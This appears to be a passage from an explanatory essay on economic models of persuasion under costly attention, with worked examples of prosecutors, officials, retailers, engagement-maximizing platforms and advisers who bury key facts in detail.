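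The 2021 version of the paper shows that the principle fails when reading is costly. The judge has no reason to study a recommendation that leaves her indifferent, and even when the recommendation is worth reading, she doesn't read it carefully enough to follow it every time.

If the judge in that courtroom faces this kind of attention cost and everything else stays the same, the prosecutor's best investigation still has two results and still clears only innocent people, but it has to be more reliable.

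| Attention cost λ | Chance of guilt when the report points to guilt | How often she convicts on such a report | Share of all defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 92% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 85% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 24% |

When the reading cost λ is 0.25, the investigation points to guilt for about one in ten innocent defendants, compared with three in seven when reading is free. The judge still acquits in 15% of the cases where the investigation points to guilt. At λ = 0.5, the prosecutor does best to disclose everything, but the judge still acquits almost a third of guilty defendants.

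In the general case described in the 2019 slides, with two states and an adviser who always wants the same action, the adviser provides more information than he would if reading took no effort, because he has to attract the decision-maker's attention. The judge therefore benefits from finding reports tiring. At λ = 0.25, she is right 89% of the time, compared with 70% when reading takes no effort, and her payoff is still 0.78 after subtracting the effort. She benefits only because the prosecutor knows that she won't bother to read a weak report.

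### What a well-meaning adviser merges

An adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals wants her to read more carefully than she does, but doesn't want to bias her. In the 2021 version, Bloedel and Segal find that he should usually not disclose everything. He fully reveals low-stakes states, but sends the same message for intermediate-stakes states as for high-stakes ones.

Suppose the gain from closing the bridge is equally likely to be −12, −4, −1, 1, 4 or 12, and λ is 2. The adviser might tell the official the exact figure, or only whether to close the bridge. He might also reveal −1 and 1 exactly but merge 4 with 12 and −4 with −12, so that for the larger figures she reads only "probably a serious reason to close" or "probably a serious reason to keep it open". The table shows how often she makes the wrong choice in each case.

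| | Full disclosure | 4 and 12 merged | Bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when 1 is at stake | 38% | 38% | 5.6% |
| Errors when 4 is at stake | 12% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Errors when 12 is at stake | 0.2% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Expected loss from errors | 0.295 | 0.222 | 0.315 |
| Attention cost | 0.689 | 0.824 | 0.957 |
| Total | 0.984 | 1.046 | 1.272 |

With full disclosure, the official is almost never wrong about the gravest cases but is fairly careless about the middling ones. Once the adviser merges the two, the official can't tell them apart, so she treats each case as if 8 were at stake. This makes her more careful with the middling cases, where her error rate falls by about ten percentage points, and slightly less careful with the gravest, where it rises by less than two.

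Adding the trivial cases to the same message would lower the average at stake from 8 to 5.7, so the decision-maker would pay less attention to the warning. She makes fewer errors overall with a bare recommendation than with full disclosure, but her expected loss is higher because too many of those errors occur when 12 is at stake.

In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a plain-language account of the paper, Bloedel describes the policy as a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and full information when it isn't. He calls the states he would reveal "intermediate" because they lie between strong reasons to act and strong reasons not to. They are the low-stakes states of the 2021 version. He adds that merging increases the total attention the decision-maker pays, as in the example, where her attention cost rises by about a fifth.

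She doesn't gain from that herself. Full disclosure has the lowest total in the table, so the objection to calling such an adviser benevolent applies here too.

### When attention becomes more expensive

In the 2021 version, higher attention costs tend to make the best disclosure more informative, although one might expect the adviser to simplify his message. The same six states show why this can happen even when the two parties share their goals. The figures are again expected losses from wrong decisions.

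| Attention cost λ | Full disclosure | 4 and 12 merged | Bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.222 | 0.315 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.59 |

At λ = 1, the official reads almost any recommendation carefully, and merging all the cases on each side into one recommendation gets her to take even the small ones seriously. At λ = 6, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time even when she can read that 12 is at stake. Merging the gravest cases with middling ones then does more harm than good, because it makes her even less accurate in the gravest cases.

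The meaning of "low stakes" therefore depends on how tiring she finds the reading. A gain of 1 is worth merging with the rest when λ = 1 but worth keeping separate when λ = 2.

Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, found a similar pattern in a different model. His decision-maker already knows something that the adviser doesn't, and she must make an effort to learn the adviser's information. As long as the required effort is small, the adviser provides more information as it increases. This tendency is more credible because it appears in two models with different assumptions, but neither model rules out exceptions.

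### When full disclosure is best

In their 2019 slides, Bloedel and Segal identify two cases in which an adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals should always disclose everything, no matter how many actions the decision-maker can choose from.

Full disclosure is best in one case where the state has only two possible values. With three or more states, Bloedel and Segal give examples in which full disclosure is worse than withholding some information, even though the decision-maker has only two actions. Lipnowski and colleagues found the same difference between two states and three or more using another attention cost, so it doesn't seem to depend on whether the effort goes into reading the message or learning the state.

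In the other case, the decision-maker has a fixed capacity for attention. When the adviser merges 4 with 12 at λ = 2, the official in the example takes in 0.41 units of information and her expected loss is 0.222. If she instead had a fixed quota of 0.41 units, her expected loss would still be 0.222 with the merged message, but only 0.181 with full disclosure. She would have no reason to stop early, and she would use the whole quota to avoid mistakes that cause large losses, as the adviser wants. Merging helps only by getting a reader who could stop early to continue.

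### Detail as a distraction

In the 2021 version, an adviser with his own agenda may also distract the decision-maker by giving her detailed information about the states in which the two want different actions. According to the 2019 slides, simple messages minimise mistakes when the two parties agree, and detailed messages induce mistakes when they don't.

Bloedel's example is an online retailer that wants to maximise revenue. Suppose it earns the same amount from every sale. Half its products are good, a quarter are disappointing, and a quarter are terrible. A customer gains 8 from buying a good product, loses 4 from a disappointing one, and loses 12 from a terrible one. Her λ is 2.

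If the retailer only marks each product "buy" or "don't buy", the customer takes "don't buy" to mean an average loss of 8 and buys only 1.8% of the bad products. If the retailer also reveals whether each bad product is disappointing or terrible, she buys 13% of the disappointing ones and 0.3% of the terrible ones, or 6.6% of all bad products. Total sales rise from 50% to 52.5% of the products she looks at, and her expected loss from mistakes rises from 0.144 to 0.204.

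This is the well-meaning adviser's policy in reverse. He merged middling cases with grave ones to make her careful about both. The retailer separates them, so that she relaxes about the disappointing products, and it loses very few sales of the terrible ones because she was hardly buying those anyway. Everything it tells her is true and relevant. (Hiding a fact among irrelevant items is a different tactic.)

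Calling this manipulation requires some qualification, because the customer could ignore the extra detail, read both kinds of warning as "don't buy", and be no worse off than before. She chooses to read less carefully because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the extra mistakes, and her net payoff rises by about 0.05. She has little reason to complain, at least if she understands this trade-off. But the detail harms other people when they bear the losses, as they do if an official approves a dangerous product.

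### An adviser who exaggerates

All these policies require the adviser to keep to his rule after he learns the state. In the example with λ = 2, suppose he has promised full disclosure and then discovers that closing the bridge is worth 4. If he reports 4, the official makes the wrong choice 12% of the time. If he reports 12 and she believes him, she is wrong only 0.2% of the time, so he has a reason to lie even though he wants the same thing she does.

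If the adviser would report 12 whenever the gain is positive, the decision-maker can work this out, so she learns from "12" only that the gain is positive. The 2019 slides show that without commitment, an adviser who shares her goals can convey at most the sign of the state. She then knows which action is better but not how much is at stake, as often happens with emails marked "urgent".

Without commitment, the adviser can only make a bare recommendation. At λ = 2, this leads to an expected loss of 0.315, compared with 0.222 when he can commit to merging 4 with 12 and 0.295 when he can commit to full disclosure. At λ = 1, a bare recommendation is the best of the three policies, so he loses nothing by being unable to commit. The loss from lacking commitment is larger when reading is tiring enough that the decision-maker needs to know which warnings are serious.

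The result applies to messages that the official can't verify. If the adviser has to attach the engineer's calculations, and she can easily check a number, he can't pass off a 4 as a 12. A long working relationship might also restrain him, since an official who has closed several bridges for no good reason will remember who advised it. Bloedel and Segal's model leaves this out because it covers a single decision.

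### When wording alone matters

Mutual information does not depend on how a message is worded. In this model, distinguishing a red flag from a green one therefore takes the same amount of attention as distinguishing two dense paragraphs that differ by the word "not", if both pairs carry the same news with the same probabilities.

In 2019, Bloedel and Segal listed as an open question how to design messages when the cost of attention is not based on mutual information. By 2021 they were exploring how the adviser's "language" matters under such costs. Bloedel explains that, depending on the cost, the adviser may do best to simplify his language or to complicate it, even though the information stays the same. For example, an online retailer might change only the colour or font of a product description.

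An adviser's wording can affect how many mistakes the reader makes only in models where some messages take more attention to tell apart than others. In these models, a well-meaning adviser could use two very different phrases for "close" and "keep open", so that the official makes fewer mistakes for the same effort. A retailer that profits from buyers' mistakes could describe good and disappointing products in nearly the same words. Neither withholds any information, so a full-disclosure rule wouldn't affect them.

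### The one-page summary and the full file

In their 2019 slides, Bloedel and Segal ask whether to give the boss all the details or just an executive summary. The case for the details is that they give her the widest choice of things to learn and may attract her attention, while the case for a summary is that a direct recommendation is easier to take in.

An adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals usually does best to write a short, firm recommendation when the case is clear and to set out the particulars when it is close. In this model, close decisions call for the longest files, even though mistakes in them do the least damage. Many offices probably write their longest files for the gravest decisions instead.

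By contrast, an adviser who wants one particular answer keeps the case for that answer simple and goes into detail about the cases against it. If an official receives one-line notes whenever her adviser favours a project and finely graded assessments whenever the facts are against it, she has some reason to wonder whether he wants a particular answer. This is only a hint, because an honest adviser may also have more to explain when a project is flawed.

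To choose between a summary and a file, the adviser also needs to know how tiring the decision-maker finds the reading. In the bridge example, merging 4 with 12 lowers the expected loss by 0.07 if λ is 2 and raises it by 0.18 if λ is 6. If he can't tell which value is closer to the truth, giving her the exact figures is safer.

In this model, however, full disclosure can be very short. The one-line note "closing the bridge is worth 12" reveals the state completely. The results therefore concern how finely the adviser should distinguish between cases, and they don't justify sending a hundred pages when one would make the same distinctions.

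## Models of persuading someone who may stop paying attention

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the decision-maker chooses how closely to read. Many busy people choose only whether to open the file and whether to stop partway through. This is a problem for an adviser who wants the same action whatever the facts are, because a decision-maker who ignores him does what she would have done anyway.

### A judge who may leave the report unopened

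Suppose the judge from the courtroom example loses k if she reads the prosecutor's report, whatever it contains. A correct verdict is still worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, and 30% of defendants are guilty. When she decides whether to read the report, she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation but not its result.

The report that is best for the prosecutor when reading takes no effort gives the judge no benefit. She therefore leaves it unopened and acquits everyone if reading takes any effort at all (k > 0).

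To get the report read, the prosecutor has to make it more accurate. Compared with acquitting all 100 defendants, each guilty person the judge convicts adds one correct verdict, and each innocent person she convicts takes one away. If the report points to all 30 guilty defendants and n innocent ones, the judge gains 30 − n correct verdicts, and she opens it only if that gain is at least 100k. At k = 0.1, n can be no more than 20, so the prosecutor has to cut false convictions from three in seven innocent defendants to two in seven. Total convictions fall from 60% to 50%.

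| Reading cost k | Innocent defendants convicted | All defendants convicted | Correct verdicts | Judge's payoff after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in 7 | 60% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 2 in 7 | 50% | 80% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 40% | 90% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | None | 30% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Above 0.3 | None | 0% | 70% | 0.70 |

The judge's net gain is always zero, because the prosecutor gives her just enough information to make up for the effort of reading, k. Her reluctance to read benefits innocent defendants instead. At k = 0.3, the prosecutor has to tell her the whole truth. Above that, even a perfect report isn't worth reading, and every guilty defendant goes free.

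### A judge who can skim

The decision-maker does better if she can also read carelessly. *Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021) models an adviser who always wants the same action and a decision-maker who can read his signal as closely as she likes. The model assumes two possible states and a posterior-separable attention cost. According to Dall'Ara's summary, the best signal has two messages, the decision-maker reads it in full, and the adviser provides more information as attention becomes more costly.

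Suppose the judge can skim and has the quadratic attention cost from Lipnowski and colleagues' model, with κ = 0.25. The prosecutor's best report still clears only innocent people, but when it points to guilt it has to be right 59% of the time, up from 50% when reading is free. He wins convictions against 51% of defendants. The judge is right 79% of the time, and her attention cost is 0.04, so her net payoff is about 0.745. If the same 0.04 were instead a fixed cost of opening the report, he could win convictions against 56% of defendants and her net payoff would be 0.70.

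A judge who can only open the report or leave it unopened considers whether reading it is worthwhile overall. A judge who can skim also considers whether the last bit of care is worthwhile, since she could read a little faster, miss a few findings of guilt and acquit those defendants. The prosecutor has to make even that last bit of care worthwhile, so the judge gains from the rest of her reading. Bloedel and Segal's judge, who could also read less carefully, gained for a similar reason.

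### Readers the adviser doesn't know

The prosecutor in the table can leave the judge with no net gain because he knows exactly how much effort reading takes her. Suppose instead that he faces many judges he can't tell apart, half with a k of 0.1 and half with a k of 0.25. A report designed for the first group gets 50% of defendants convicted in their courts and none elsewhere, or 25% overall. A more accurate report, designed for the second group, gets 35% convicted everywhere, so he chooses that one. The judges with the lower k now gain 0.15 each, because the report has to be accurate enough for the other judges to read it. But if four-fifths of the judges have the lower k, he does better to design the report for them alone, which gets 40% convicted overall.

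In Dall'Ara's general model of this problem, the decision-maker's effort is the probability that she reads the adviser's message. If she doesn't read it, she acts on her prior. More effort reduces her payoff by more, whatever the message contains, so she can spend an evening's effort on a news feed and learn nothing. In Bloedel and Segal's model and in Lipnowski and colleagues', by contrast, giving full attention to an uninformative message doesn't reduce her payoff.

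Unlike the adviser, the decision-maker also knows how burdensome she finds effort and how good her alternative is. Suppose a ministry wants mayors to adopt a scheme whose benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A mayor adopts it if she expects it to bring more benefit than spending the money on something else.

In the first case, the ministry knows the mayor's alternative is worth 0.6. If reading takes her no effort, the ministry does best to send her the same favourable message whenever the benefit is above 0.2. The benefit then averages exactly 0.6 when she gets the message, and she adopts 80% of the time. If reading takes 0.035 of effort, the ministry can send that message only when the benefit is above 0.3. She then adopts 70% of the time, and expects a benefit of 0.65 when she does. If reading takes 0.08 of effort, the ministry has to tell her exactly when the scheme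 beats her alternative, and she adopts 40% of the time. As with the judge, she gains nothing after subtracting the effort.

When the ministry doesn't know the mayors' alternatives, it also has to consider who will read its report. Mayors who are close to undecided have the most to gain from reading. If the ministry discloses everything and reading lowers a mayor's payoff by 0.05, mayors whose alternatives are worth between 0.32 and 0.68 read the report. Those with worse alternatives adopt the scheme without reading, and those with better ones reject it without reading. The ministry would like sceptics to read, because they would otherwise reject the scheme, but it would prefer that enthusiasts didn't, because reading could only lead them to reject it.

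### Merging the good news

Dall'Ara finds that the adviser can do best with *upper censorship*, a signal that reveals low states and merges all high states into one message. For example, the ministry might publish the exact benefit whenever it is below 0.4, and otherwise say only that it is at least 0.4. The result requires the values of people's alternatives either to cluster around a single peak, with fewer people at either extreme, or to be spread evenly.

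The reason is easiest to see when reading takes no effort. Mayors adopt the scheme if the benefit they expect exceeds the value of their alternative. If most alternatives are worth about 0.6, the share of mayors who adopt rises slowly at first as the expected benefit grows, then steeply, and then levels off. While the share rises at an increasing rate, the ministry gains from spreading out the mayors' beliefs, so it reveals low benefits exactly. Where the share levels off, the ministry gains from merging beliefs, because telling mayors that an already attractive scheme is superb persuades few more of them to adopt. *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* shows that when attention takes no effort, upper censorship is best for every prior if and only if the adviser's payoff has this S-shape.

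When reading takes effort, the adviser has more reason to reveal information, because he can win back some sceptics by raising the point above which he merges benefits. If the ministry merges all benefits above 0.4, the favourable message implies an average benefit of 0.7. If the effort of reading is equivalent to 0.05, mayors with alternatives worth more than 0.62 no longer read. If the ministry merges only benefits above 0.5, mayors with alternatives worth up to 0.65 still read. Enthusiasts near the lower limit are unaffected, because the ministry reveals the low benefits relevant to them in both cases.

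Dall'Ara proves that a small cost of effort makes the adviser more informative, assuming that everyone has the same cost, that this cost is proportional to effort, and that the peak in people's alternatives is strict. The proof covers only small costs, so it doesn't show that busier readers always get better information.

In Bloedel and Segal's model, upper censorship is also best for an adviser who always wants the same action. Their retailer followed a similar policy when it described its good products in one word and its bad ones in detail. But the retailer's policy worked by making customers careless about some of the warnings, whereas Dall'Ara's decision-makers take in either the whole message or none of it.

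### One report or a menu

The ministry might offer a menu of reports, such as a technical appendix for sceptical mayors and a short brochure for enthusiasts. Each mayor would say what kind of reader she is and receive the matching report. Kolotilin, Li and colleagues showed in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that such menus achieve nothing that a single public report can't when paying attention takes no effort. Dall'Ara extends this result to cases where it does take effort. For any menu from which people willingly choose the report meant for them, a single report leads each person to the same effort and action as the menu would.

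A mayor's effort depends only on how much the report is worth to her, given her alternative. Offered a menu of reports, she picks the one worth most to her. Dall'Ara shows how to build a single report that is worth as much to each mayor as her favourite on the menu, so each puts in the same effort as she would with the menu.

The theorem is about people who sort themselves, so it doesn't show that personalised persuasion is harmless. An adviser who knows each person's alternative can do much better. Suppose the mayors' alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and reading is free. However the ministry designs a public report or a menu, half of the mayors adopt on average. If it could look up each mayor's alternative in her spending records and write to her privately, it could raise adoption to 75%. It would tell the enthusiasts nothing and send each sceptic a message just favourable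 enough to persuade her to adopt.

### A judge who can end the hearing

In all these examples, the adviser hands over a finished report. But evidence often takes time to produce, and the listener can leave before it is complete. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) models an adviser who investigates in front of the decision-maker. At each moment he chooses what to look for, both of them see what turns up, and she either decides or waits for more. Each moment of investigation takes some effort from both of them. The adviser can't promise what he will look for later, so he has much less power to commit than Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

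Stronger evidence takes longer to find. If the judge currently gives guilt a probability of p, evidence that would move her to q turns up at the rate

λp(1 − p)/|q − p|

Suppose λ, the speed of the investigation, is once per hour. When the judge thinks guilt is 30% likely, evidence that would raise her estimate to exactly 50% arrives about once an hour, while proof of guilt takes more than three hours on average.

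The prosecutor could recreate his best investigation from the free-reading case by searching for proof of innocence. The longer he searches without finding any, the more likely guilt becomes, and after about 51 minutes the judge would think guilt 50% likely and convict. But this investigation is worth nothing to her, so she would acquit the defendant at the start rather than sit through it.

Che and colleagues prove that, however little effort listening takes, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser persuades nobody. Suppose the judge expects to learn nothing useful and is about to acquit. With only a moment left, the prosecutor looks for the evidence that could change her verdict fastest, which is evidence that raises her belief in guilt to exactly 50%. At that point she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so the evidence is worth nothing to her and she is right to stop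 listening.

In other equilibria, she listens. Suppose each hour of listening lowers her payoff by 0.1, and she expects the prosecutor to keep searching for proof of innocence until she is 60% sure of guilt. She will be right 80% of the time, and the hearing will last 53 minutes on average. Her expected payoff after subtracting the effort is about 0.71, slightly more than the 0.70 she gets by acquitting at once, so she stays. She would also stay if the prosecutor aimed to make her just over 58% sure. If each hour lowered her payoff by only 0.01, that target could be as low as 51%.

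When the judge expects more evidence, the prosecutor gains nothing by stopping to ask for a conviction as soon as the judge thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. She won't convict just because he pauses, but will wait for him to resume. This gives him a reason to continue, so she is right to expect more evidence.

As the effort of listening approaches zero, expectations like these can support anything from the prosecutor's best outcome to full disclosure, and the equilibrium without persuasion also remains possible. The model therefore doesn't determine how much an impatient listener will learn, but it explains why listeners might give very different amounts of attention to two advisers with the same evidence and motives. Che and colleagues contrast this with two earlier models of gradual persuasion, in which the listener couldn't decide until the adviser had finished, and persuasion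 never failed completely.

### How a pitch unfolds

The adviser's tactics depend on how close he is to success. When a buyer is nearly convinced, a salesperson can mention a side effect that few customers experience and then check whether it would affect this one. It usually wouldn't, and the buyer's confidence rises. Che and colleagues call this *confidence building*.

If the buyer is about to leave, building confidence takes too long. The salesperson may instead describe a feature that only a few buyers need, hoping this buyer is one of them. This is *confidence spending*, because the buyer usually doesn't need the feature and becomes more doubtful. To avoid using up the buyer's confidence, the salesperson can look for a breakthrough and a disqualifying fact at the same time, in proportions that keep the buyer's belief unchanged until one turns up.

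Zhang (2024), in *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded*, a working paper, gives another reason for persuading slowly. A founder asks an investor for $600 million for a business that is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or nothing. The ideal pitch would succeed five times in six, but it is too complicated for a lift ride. She has two shorter ones:

| Pitch | Favourable if the business is good | Favourable if it is bad | Investor's belief after a favourable pitch | Investor's belief after an unfavourable pitch |
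|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

Pitch A succeeds half the time. When it fails, the investor's belief drops to 20%, and neither pitch can then raise it to the 60% he needs. Pitch B succeeds only 40% of the time, but when it fails it leaves his belief at 33%, so pitch A can still persuade him in a second meeting. Starting with B and following it with A raises the founder's chance of success to 64%.

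Zhang points out that the adviser chooses to disclose evidence piecemeal in this way, though an observer might think the evidence couldn't arrive any faster. Even with as many attempts as she likes, the adviser can't do as well with an inattentive listener as she could with a fully attentive one.

Zhang focuses on the founder's chances, but the investor does worse under this strategy. His expected profit falls from $100 million with pitch A alone to $76 million with B followed by A, because he invests more often and on weaker evidence, and he may sit through two meetings. The example assumes which pitches fit into a lift ride and that a founder whose pitch fails gets a second hearing, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

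### Advisers who want the attention itself

The prosecutor wants the judge to convict, ideally after listening for only a minute. A website funded by advertising earns money while the user is reading, so its owner may not care what she decides afterwards.

Building on earlier work on media capture, Dall'Ara considers a mixture of the two, in which a ruler owns the newspapers, collects their advertising revenue and wants public support. The ruler can do best by revealing bad news exactly and dividing good news into two messages. The extra distinction makes the newspapers more useful to some people who would otherwise not read them.

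*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) studies an adviser who wants only attention. The adviser is a platform that decides what information to show a user over time. The user can process only so much information per hour, gives up something for every hour she stays, and can leave whenever she likes. She leaves if the platform satisfies her curiosity immediately, and she never starts if she expects nothing useful from it.

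In one of their examples, with their unit of time taken to be an hour, a user has to choose between two options, each equally likely to be right. The right choice gives her 1 and the wrong one −1. She loses 2 for each hour she delays, and she can take in one unit of information per hour, measured by entropy in natural logarithms. If she could choose what to see, she would stop when she was 73% sure, after an average of about 7 minutes, and her net gain would be 0.24.

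The platform wants to keep her for as long as possible without driving her away. The longest it can hold her is the point at which the better decision is worth exactly the time it takes. If she leaves with a probability q of being right, the condition is

2q − 1 = 2(ln 2 − h(q))

The left side is what she gains from a better choice. On the right, h(q) is the entropy of her final belief, so the bracket is the average number of hours she needs to reach it. The solution is q ≈ 0.92. She stays for about 25 minutes on average, nearly four times as long as she would like, and ends up no better off than if the platform didn't exist.

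### How rare messages hold a reader

The platform achieves this by *dilution*. Most of the time it shows her nothing that changes her mind about the decision. At random moments, on average once every 25 minutes in the example, it shows her an item that makes her 92% sure of one option, and she leaves.

After 20 minutes without such an item, she is still undecided and has the same chance of seeing one in the next minute as when she started, so continuing is worthwhile if starting was. If the platform had informed her gradually, she would have passed 73%, found the rest not worth the wait and left. Hébert and Zhong also give an example in which beliefs can only change gradually, and the user gets the outcome she would have chosen. The platform's power to take everything therefore depends on its ability to deliver information in large pieces.

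The platform doesn't need to commit to its plan in advance either, although the prosecutor usually does. The user would leave if she became more certain partway through, because the remaining information would be worth less than her time. If she became less certain, it would be worth more than her time, and the platform would have an incentive to stretch it out further. The only plan the platform will reliably carry out therefore keeps her exactly as uncertain as she was at the start until a decisive item arrives.

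The user ends up more certain than she would have chosen to be, but when she is 92% sure, she is still right 92% of the time. Her decision is better than it would have been after 7 minutes, but it takes more effort than she thinks the improvement is worth, as in the case of the well-meaning adviser who got the official to read more.

What the user learns about depends on how the platform earns money. If it profits from all attention equally, it gives her only information relevant to her decision, but more of it than she wants. Hébert and Zhong call this "narrow but deep" and compare it to the rabbit holes that recommendation algorithms are said to lead people into. If it profits only when she takes in something irrelevant, such as an advertisement, it gives her a "broad but noisy" mixture. With an entropy cost, she then gets exactly the useful information she would have chosen, mixed with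 advertising that she can't separate from it. Hébert and Zhong also apply the model to a teacher whose students care only about passing a test, where the extra learning looks more benign.

Other models without a limit on how fast people process information also predict rare, decisive messages and no gain for the user. Hébert and Zhong say the closest to theirs is the one-adviser case in a 2020 paper by Jan Knoepfle, which is mainly about competing advisers. In these models, the decisive message reveals the whole truth, so the user's final beliefs aren't biased in the same way. The user in the example above would wait 30 minutes on average and then learn the answer for certain.

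The result that the user gains nothing depends on the extreme assumptions that the platform knows exactly what she wants and controls everything she sees. A platform that had to guess what users want would probably leave some of them better off, just as the prosecutor left some judges better off when he couldn't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) offer a rival explanation for why people spend hours on sites that they say do little for them. In their account, users' preferences are inconsistent over time, whereas Hébert and Zhong's user is fully rational and would make the same choice again.

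### Where inattention offers no protection

A reluctant reader can force an adviser to be more informative, but only if the adviser dislikes the decision the reader would make without reading. If 60% of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict everyone without opening a report, so the prosecutor would investigate nothing, however much effort reading took. Similarly, an adviser who wants projects approved gains nothing by informing an official who approves them unless she comes across a reason not to.

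The judge's reluctance to pay attention also does not change what the prosecutor wants. He gives up only as many false convictions as he has to. At k = 0.1, the judge gets 20 verdicts in 100 wrong, and all 20 are convictions of innocent people.

Access to other sources doesn't reliably help the decision-maker. Matysková and Montes find that when she can make her own inquiries at a cost, the threat that she will do so hurts the adviser. But he changes his signal in response, and she can end up worse off than if she had no other source.

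Making reports easier to read can also backfire. If the prosecutor finds a clearer format that lowers k from 0.1 to 0.05, he can get five more innocent people convicted for every 100 defendants, and the judge will still read the report. Correct verdicts fall from 80% to 75%, while her net payoff stays at 0.70. She benefits only if the report becomes easier to read after he has settled on the investigation, for instance because her own clerk summarises it. Once he expects the clerk's summary, he can design the next investigation around it.

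## Models of flooding with detail and of rival advisers

Some advisers gain when a file becomes harder to read. Suppose the official is already inclined to approve a scheme, but the law requires the scheme's adviser to disclose an awkward fact. The adviser can surround the fact with so much other material that the official probably won't find it.

### Communication as joint work

Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, treat communication as a task for two people. The adviser works at explaining and the decision-maker works at understanding, and each chooses how hard to try without seeing what the other does. In the simplest version, she understands his case with probability

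p = xy

where x is his effort and y is her attention, both between 0 and 1. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, she understands 40% of the time. Ten more points of attention would add eight points to her chance of understanding, but only four if x were 0.4. Each therefore tries harder when the other does, and communication can collapse if either expects the other not to bother.

Their example is a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute can only ask whether the author is competent and honest, so the proof is little better than cheap talk to him. A mathematician with more time can check the proof and use it as evidence.

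In this model, an official can gain less when she trusts her adviser more. Suppose a scheme is worth 1 to the official if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The adviser wants it approved whether or not it is good, which he doesn't know. If the official thinks it has a 45% chance of being good, she will refuse it unless she understands the case for it, so he explains. With a 40% chance of understanding, she gains 0.18 on average, before subtracting her effort. If she thinks the chance is 55%, she will approve the scheme unread. Like the prosecutor whose judge would convict anyway, the adviser then has no reason to inform her. Dewatripont and Tirole describe this as taking her for granted, and it lowers her average gain to 0.10.

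This problem doesn't arise when the official has to understand a scheme to carry it out. She could get the same effect by refusing whatever she doesn't understand. In the example, the adviser would then have to explain the scheme, and the same 40% chance of understanding it would give her 0.22 instead of 0.10. But she would turn down 60% of good schemes, and she would have to keep to the rule even when a scheme she hadn't understood looked worth approving.

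Dewatripont and Tirole also let the adviser send *cues*, which concern his credibility rather than the scheme, such as his track record or an endorsement. Favourable cues make the decision-maker listen more closely, unless they are so favourable that she approves without listening. They also mention that managers may bury a board of directors in minor information to delay it in finding what matters.

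### One fact among forty annexes

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) focuses on that tactic. In its model, the decision-maker learns from cues which topics exist and which might deserve attention. She can examine cues, which takes effort, and then study only a few topics in depth.

Suppose the official can read only three of a proposal's annexes, and the one that matters looks like the rest. Her chance of finding it is 75% if there are 4 annexes and 7.5% if there are 40.

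How much this harms her depends on what the annex contains. Suppose the scheme has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −2, and the annex reveals which. The scheme is worth 0.4 on average, so she will approve it if she learns nothing. Finding the annex spares her a loss of 2 in a fifth of cases, which adds another 0.4 on average. She has to set aside time worth 0.1 to read three annexes.

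| Annexes | Chance that three include the one that matters | Average gain from reading three | Does she read? | Schemes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | Yes | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.30 | Yes | 85% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.12 | Yes | 94% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 0.03 | No | 100% |

She stops reading once there are 13 annexes, so the adviser doesn't need 40. At that point, she is as badly informed as if he had disclosed nothing, although he has obeyed the law and every annex is accurate. This is *information overload*: more information is available and she learns less. (Bloedel and Segal's retailer distracted its customers with detail that was relevant to their choice, whereas these extra annexes have no bearing on it.)

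Persson proves that when disclosure is compulsory and the decision-maker would otherwise approve, the adviser sends a growing number of irrelevant cues as they become easier to send, which leaves the decision-maker worse off. This works only if adding annexes takes little effort. An adviser who wants to turn a refusal into an approval instead points the decision-maker to the most promising facts.

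A rational official doesn't take a thick file as a warning in Persson's model because the adviser doesn't know what she will conclude from the relevant fact. He would bury it under the same pile whether the scheme was good or bad, so she learns nothing from the pile. If he knew the annex was harmless, he would have a reason to put it on top, and she could suspect any adviser who didn't. Flooding is therefore probably less effective when advisers know their own facts well and the official knows that they do.

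Persson's main illustration is a Pew Health Group analysis of current accounts at the ten largest US banks. The banks' disclosure statements had a median length of 111 pages, and none gave the key information about fees on a single page. The fees were hard to find, as the model predicts, but a bank might also write long statements because its lawyers want protection from lawsuits.

### Plain labels and complicated products

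A regulator could respond by dictating the format as well as the content, for instance by requiring a short list of everything relevant in plain words. Persson argues that the adviser can then change the product or proposal itself, which she calls *complexification*. He splits it into more parts, or adds parts that cancel each other out, so that its total value stays the same but the decision-maker has to understand more of it to work out that value. A landlord can turn one monthly rent into a lower rent plus charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in.

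Suppose the official would refuse any scheme costing more than £9 million. She expects this one to cost £8 million, but it will cost £10 million. If the cost appears on one line, she reads it and refuses. The adviser instead divides the scheme into twenty contracts of £500,000 each and lists them all clearly. She has time to read only three. She had expected each contract to cost about £400,000, so she finds £300,000 of extra cost, raises her estimate to £8.3 million and approves the scheme.

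The example works only if she doesn't extrapolate. If she guessed that the other seventeen contracts were like the three she read, she would arrive at £10 million. Persson assumes that one part reveals little about the others because the decision-maker doesn't know how the adviser divided up the whole. This is reasonable for a phone contract with a discount, a bonus and a cancellation fee, but less so for twenty similar building contracts. Only experiments can show how well people make such inferences.

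Persson concludes that disclosure rules may be useless against complexification and that regulators may have to control product design. A simpler, less intrusive policy would sometimes be enough. Requiring the total cost on the first line would defeat the adviser in this example. It wouldn't help as much with charges that depend on what the customer does later, such as overdraft fees, because nobody can add them up in advance.

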